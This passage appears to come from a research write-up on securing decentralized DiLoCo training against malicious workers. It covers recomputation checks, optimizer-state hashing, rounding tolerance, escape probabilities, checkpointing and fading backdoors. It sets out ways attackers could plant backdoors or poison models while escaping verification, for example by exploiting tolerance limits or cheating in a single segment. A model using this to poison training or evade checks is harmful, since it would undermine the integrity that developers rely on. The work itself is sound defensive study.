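In the main test, 16 workers, seven of them malicious, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The malicious workers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step until the others banned them, which usually took no more than 150 steps. With one validator per step, an attacker had about a 4% chance of being checked by an honest worker at each step, so it would last about 27 steps on average.

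With strong clipping and one validator, the classifier recovered from every attack except the small coordinated shifts of Baruch and colleagues. It needed two validators, which took an eighth of the computing power, to recover from those. Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines with seven attackers and one validator. The model recovered from the attacks much faster than it could have reached the same loss from scratch. This test left out the small shifts because the attackers would have had to exchange gradients an extra time at every step.

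To stop one person from joining under many names, the system can require newcomers to compute gradients correctly for some time before their work counts. An attacker's influence then depends on its computing power rather than on the number of accounts it opens.

### Recomputing a whole round

In all of these tests, a check required one gradient computation, and every worker already had the model needed for it. Recomputing a DiLoCo update means repeating a whole round of local training, which takes as long as the original on similar hardware. Unless the server waits for the check to finish, it will have applied the update by then, and DiLoCo's momentum will have carried part of it into later rounds.

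The checker also needs more than the shared model and the right text. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) studies a related case, in which a customer checks the work of a company it paid to fine-tune a model. To repeat any part of the training, the customer needs AdamW's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the place in the data. Omitting any of these can change the result even if the starting weights are right.

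The server does not have the AdamW averages that DiLoCo's workers carry from round to round. For a model of Covenant-72B's size, the two sets of averages take up 576 GB at four bytes per value. Uploading them at the 110 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues assumed would take almost 12 hours, while a round took about 21 minutes. Compression adds another private vector, the error-feedback buffer, which would take almost six more hours to send. At that speed, a worker could not keep up even if the server checked only one round in ten.

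A developer could avoid sending the averages by resetting them to zero at the start of every round. Any checker would then know the starting state, though the reset might slow training, especially when rounds are short.

An attacker could also falsify the averages. If a worker could invent them when a check begins, it could choose ones that push the repeated training in whatever direction it wants. Each worker should therefore publish a hash of its averages at the end of each round, before it knows which rounds will be checked. The hash only prevents the worker from changing the averages later, so if it cheated in round 10 and then trained correctly from the resulting averages, a check of round 11 would find nothing wrong.

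Repeating the training also can't detect bad data that the worker was allowed to choose. Gorbunov and colleagues' random seeds solve this problem when all workers draw their data from a shared collection. In federated learning, the data stay private, so nobody else can repeat the training.

### Rounding errors over many steps

Two honest computers may get slightly different results from the same training. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the resulting differences can grow over many training steps.

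One solution is to make every machine calculate identically. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens using operations with a fixed order and fixed rounding. Anyone can repeat a training step on an ordinary processor or graphics card and get a bit-for-bit identical result. Training this way cost about five times as much as with standard optimized software. Xia and colleagues required only that the checker use the same type of chip and the same software. Their records and exact arithmetic added 13% to 50% to training time for a 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the length of the text sequences. This second method would suit a company with identical machines at every site better than an open run with mixed hardware.

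The alternative is to accept small differences, but an attacker can then make harmful changes that are small enough to pass. Su and colleagues tested this with Proof-of-Learning, an older method that compares the checker's final weights with the trainer's and accepts the trainer's if the distance is small enough. They set the limit from honest runs on different chips, then let an attacker move the weights as far as the limit allowed. The table shows how often the attacker changed the model's answer on chosen examples.

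| Steps between saved states | Qwen3-4B | BERT-large | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

If a worker saves no states during a DiLoCo round, this kind of check treats the round's H steps as one interval. The limit has to allow for the honest rounding differences that build up over those steps, and an attacker can use that allowance for a deliberate change, so a larger H would give the attacker more room.

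Su and colleagues' own method, OVIG, avoided the problem in these tests, where the attack failed at every interval length, including 2,000 steps. OVIG computes gradients at both final models on the same batch and compares the differences, parameter by parameter, with those from honest runs. But it does not cover attacks on the optimizer's stored state, which is a serious gap for DiLoCo.

### How often an attacker escapes

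Even with exact recomputation, the number of local steps affects an attacker's chance of escaping. If a checker picks each unit of work with probability p, it catches at least one of k false units with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the checker checks 10% of rounds, chosen at random after the worker has published its hashes, and the attacker wants to cheat on 2,500 local steps. At H = 500, the attacker can fit these steps into five rounds, so it escapes detection with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the checker could instead check 10% of single steps, chosen independently, that probability would be 0.9²⁵⁰⁰, which is practically zero.

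| Local steps per checked unit | Units with cheating | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | practically 0% |
| 25 | 100 | 0.003% |
| 100 | 25 | 7% |
| 250 | 10 | 35% |
| 500 | 5 | 59% |
| 2,500 | 1 | 90% |

The checker repeats 10% of the training in every row. To reduce the chance of escape at H = 500 to 1%, it would have to check about 60% of the rounds.

These figures matter most for an attacker who has to cheat often, such as a worker that skips training to save money. An attacker who needs only one false message has a 90% chance of escaping detection at any H, but that message can replace 500 steps of training at H = 500 and only one at H = 1.

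A deposit can deter workers who cheat for money. If a worker that skips five rounds has a 41% chance of being caught, it loses more than it saves on average when its deposit is worth more than about 12 rounds of computing. A smaller deposit would be enough if the worker also lost its pay. But Su and colleagues' formula requires the deposit to outweigh any private benefit from the attack as well, and someone trying to plant a backdoor might value success far more than any deposit a project could reasonably demand.

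### Saving states within a round

Workers can narrow the gap by saving their full state several times per round and publishing a hash of each save. If a worker does this every 50 steps at H = 500, the checker can pick one 50-step segment and repeat only that. The 2,500 false steps now fill 50 segments, so the attacker's chance of escaping detection falls from 59% to 0.5% with the same amount of repeated training. The final state of each segment must be the starting state of the next, or the attacker could switch models between segments.

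Saving states frequently can take a lot of storage. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, the weights and AdamW averages together take up 864 GB at four bytes per value, so saving ten states per round would need 8.6 TB on each worker. Su and colleagues calculated the storage needed for a much smaller model, with 25 million parameters, trained for a million steps. Saving every state would take about 91 TiB, while saving one every 2,000 steps would take 46 GiB.

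Their checking also required much more computing when the segments were very short. With five checkers each repeating 5% of the training, total computing was 1.14 times that of unchecked training for 2,000-step segments, but 16.5 times for one-step segments. The checkers spent most of the extra time loading and verifying saved states. Lengthening the segments from one step to 100 achieved most of the reduction, bringing the total down to 1.29 times.

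Saved states help less against an attacker who can train honestly in nine segments and make the whole malicious change in the tenth. The checker would have only a 10% chance of picking the false segment, but such a large change might be visible in the size of the update.

Xia and colleagues tried to use clues of this kind. They ranked steps by how much the loss changed and how far the parameters moved, then checked more of the unusual ones. In 200-step runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, they falsified five steps by either quadrupling the learning rate or skipping the update.

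In every run, the most unusual 15% of steps included three of the five with the wrong learning rate. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those five, the checker needed 19 samples, compared with 74 if it sampled evenly. But the most unusual steps included one skipped update in one run and none in the other two. In those two runs, the checker needed 92 samples, more than with even sampling. Looking for unusual steps may expose a sudden jump, but a checker still needs random samples to catch less noticeable shortcuts, such as skipped updates.

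### Backdoors that fade

Neither the loss test nor recomputation will catch every false message, so it also matters how long the damage lasts. Later honest training can weaken a backdoor. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this weakening could serve as a defence. In the experiment, 100 trainers, half of them malicious, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. At each step, the model's owner picked one trainer at random to compute the next update. The malicious trainers added a small patch to some images and taught the model to mislabel those images.

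| Training over 10,000 steps | Backdoor success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| One malicious trainer, no honest ones | 99.80% | 79.65% |
| Half malicious, fading only | 99.52% | 80.09% |
| Half malicious, fading and checks on 10% of steps | 7.20% | 80.06% |

Waiting for the backdoor to fade did not work because the malicious trainers kept renewing it. In this setup, two malicious steps were enough to plant the backdoor, and it could survive 27 honest steps in a row. When half of the trainers are malicious, the chance that the next 28 steps are all honest is about one in 270 million.

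The simulated checks caught 90% of the false updates they examined. Each time a check caught one, the owner cut that trainer's chance of being selected in future by 20%. As malicious trainers were selected less often, honest training gradually removed the backdoor. The checks added less than 3% to the running time.

These results don't transfer directly to DiLoCo, because the trainers worked in sequence and nobody averaged their updates. In DiLoCo, a malicious worker can take part in every round, so there may be no fully honest round until the server expels that worker. But averaging weakens each malicious update, and an honest round at H = 500 contains far more training than one honest step. Edge-case backdoors may fade more slowly than a backdoor triggered by a small patch on an image.

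Seddik and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know when training will end. An attacker who knew could wait and plant the backdoor in the last few steps. Many training projects announce how many tokens they plan to use, so the end point would be hard to keep secret. A developer could instead finish training on its own machines. The Covenant-72B team did its final fine-tuning this way, on 14.8 billion tokens, but doesn't report testing whether this would remove a backdoor.

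The gradual penalties would also work poorly with few, long rounds. Over 10,000 local steps at H = 500, each worker sends only 20 messages. A server that checks 10% of them would check about two per worker, and even if a cheating worker failed both checks, two 20% penalties would leave it with 64% of its original weight. An honest worker should never fail a check based on exact recomputation, so the server would do better to expel a worker after its first failure.
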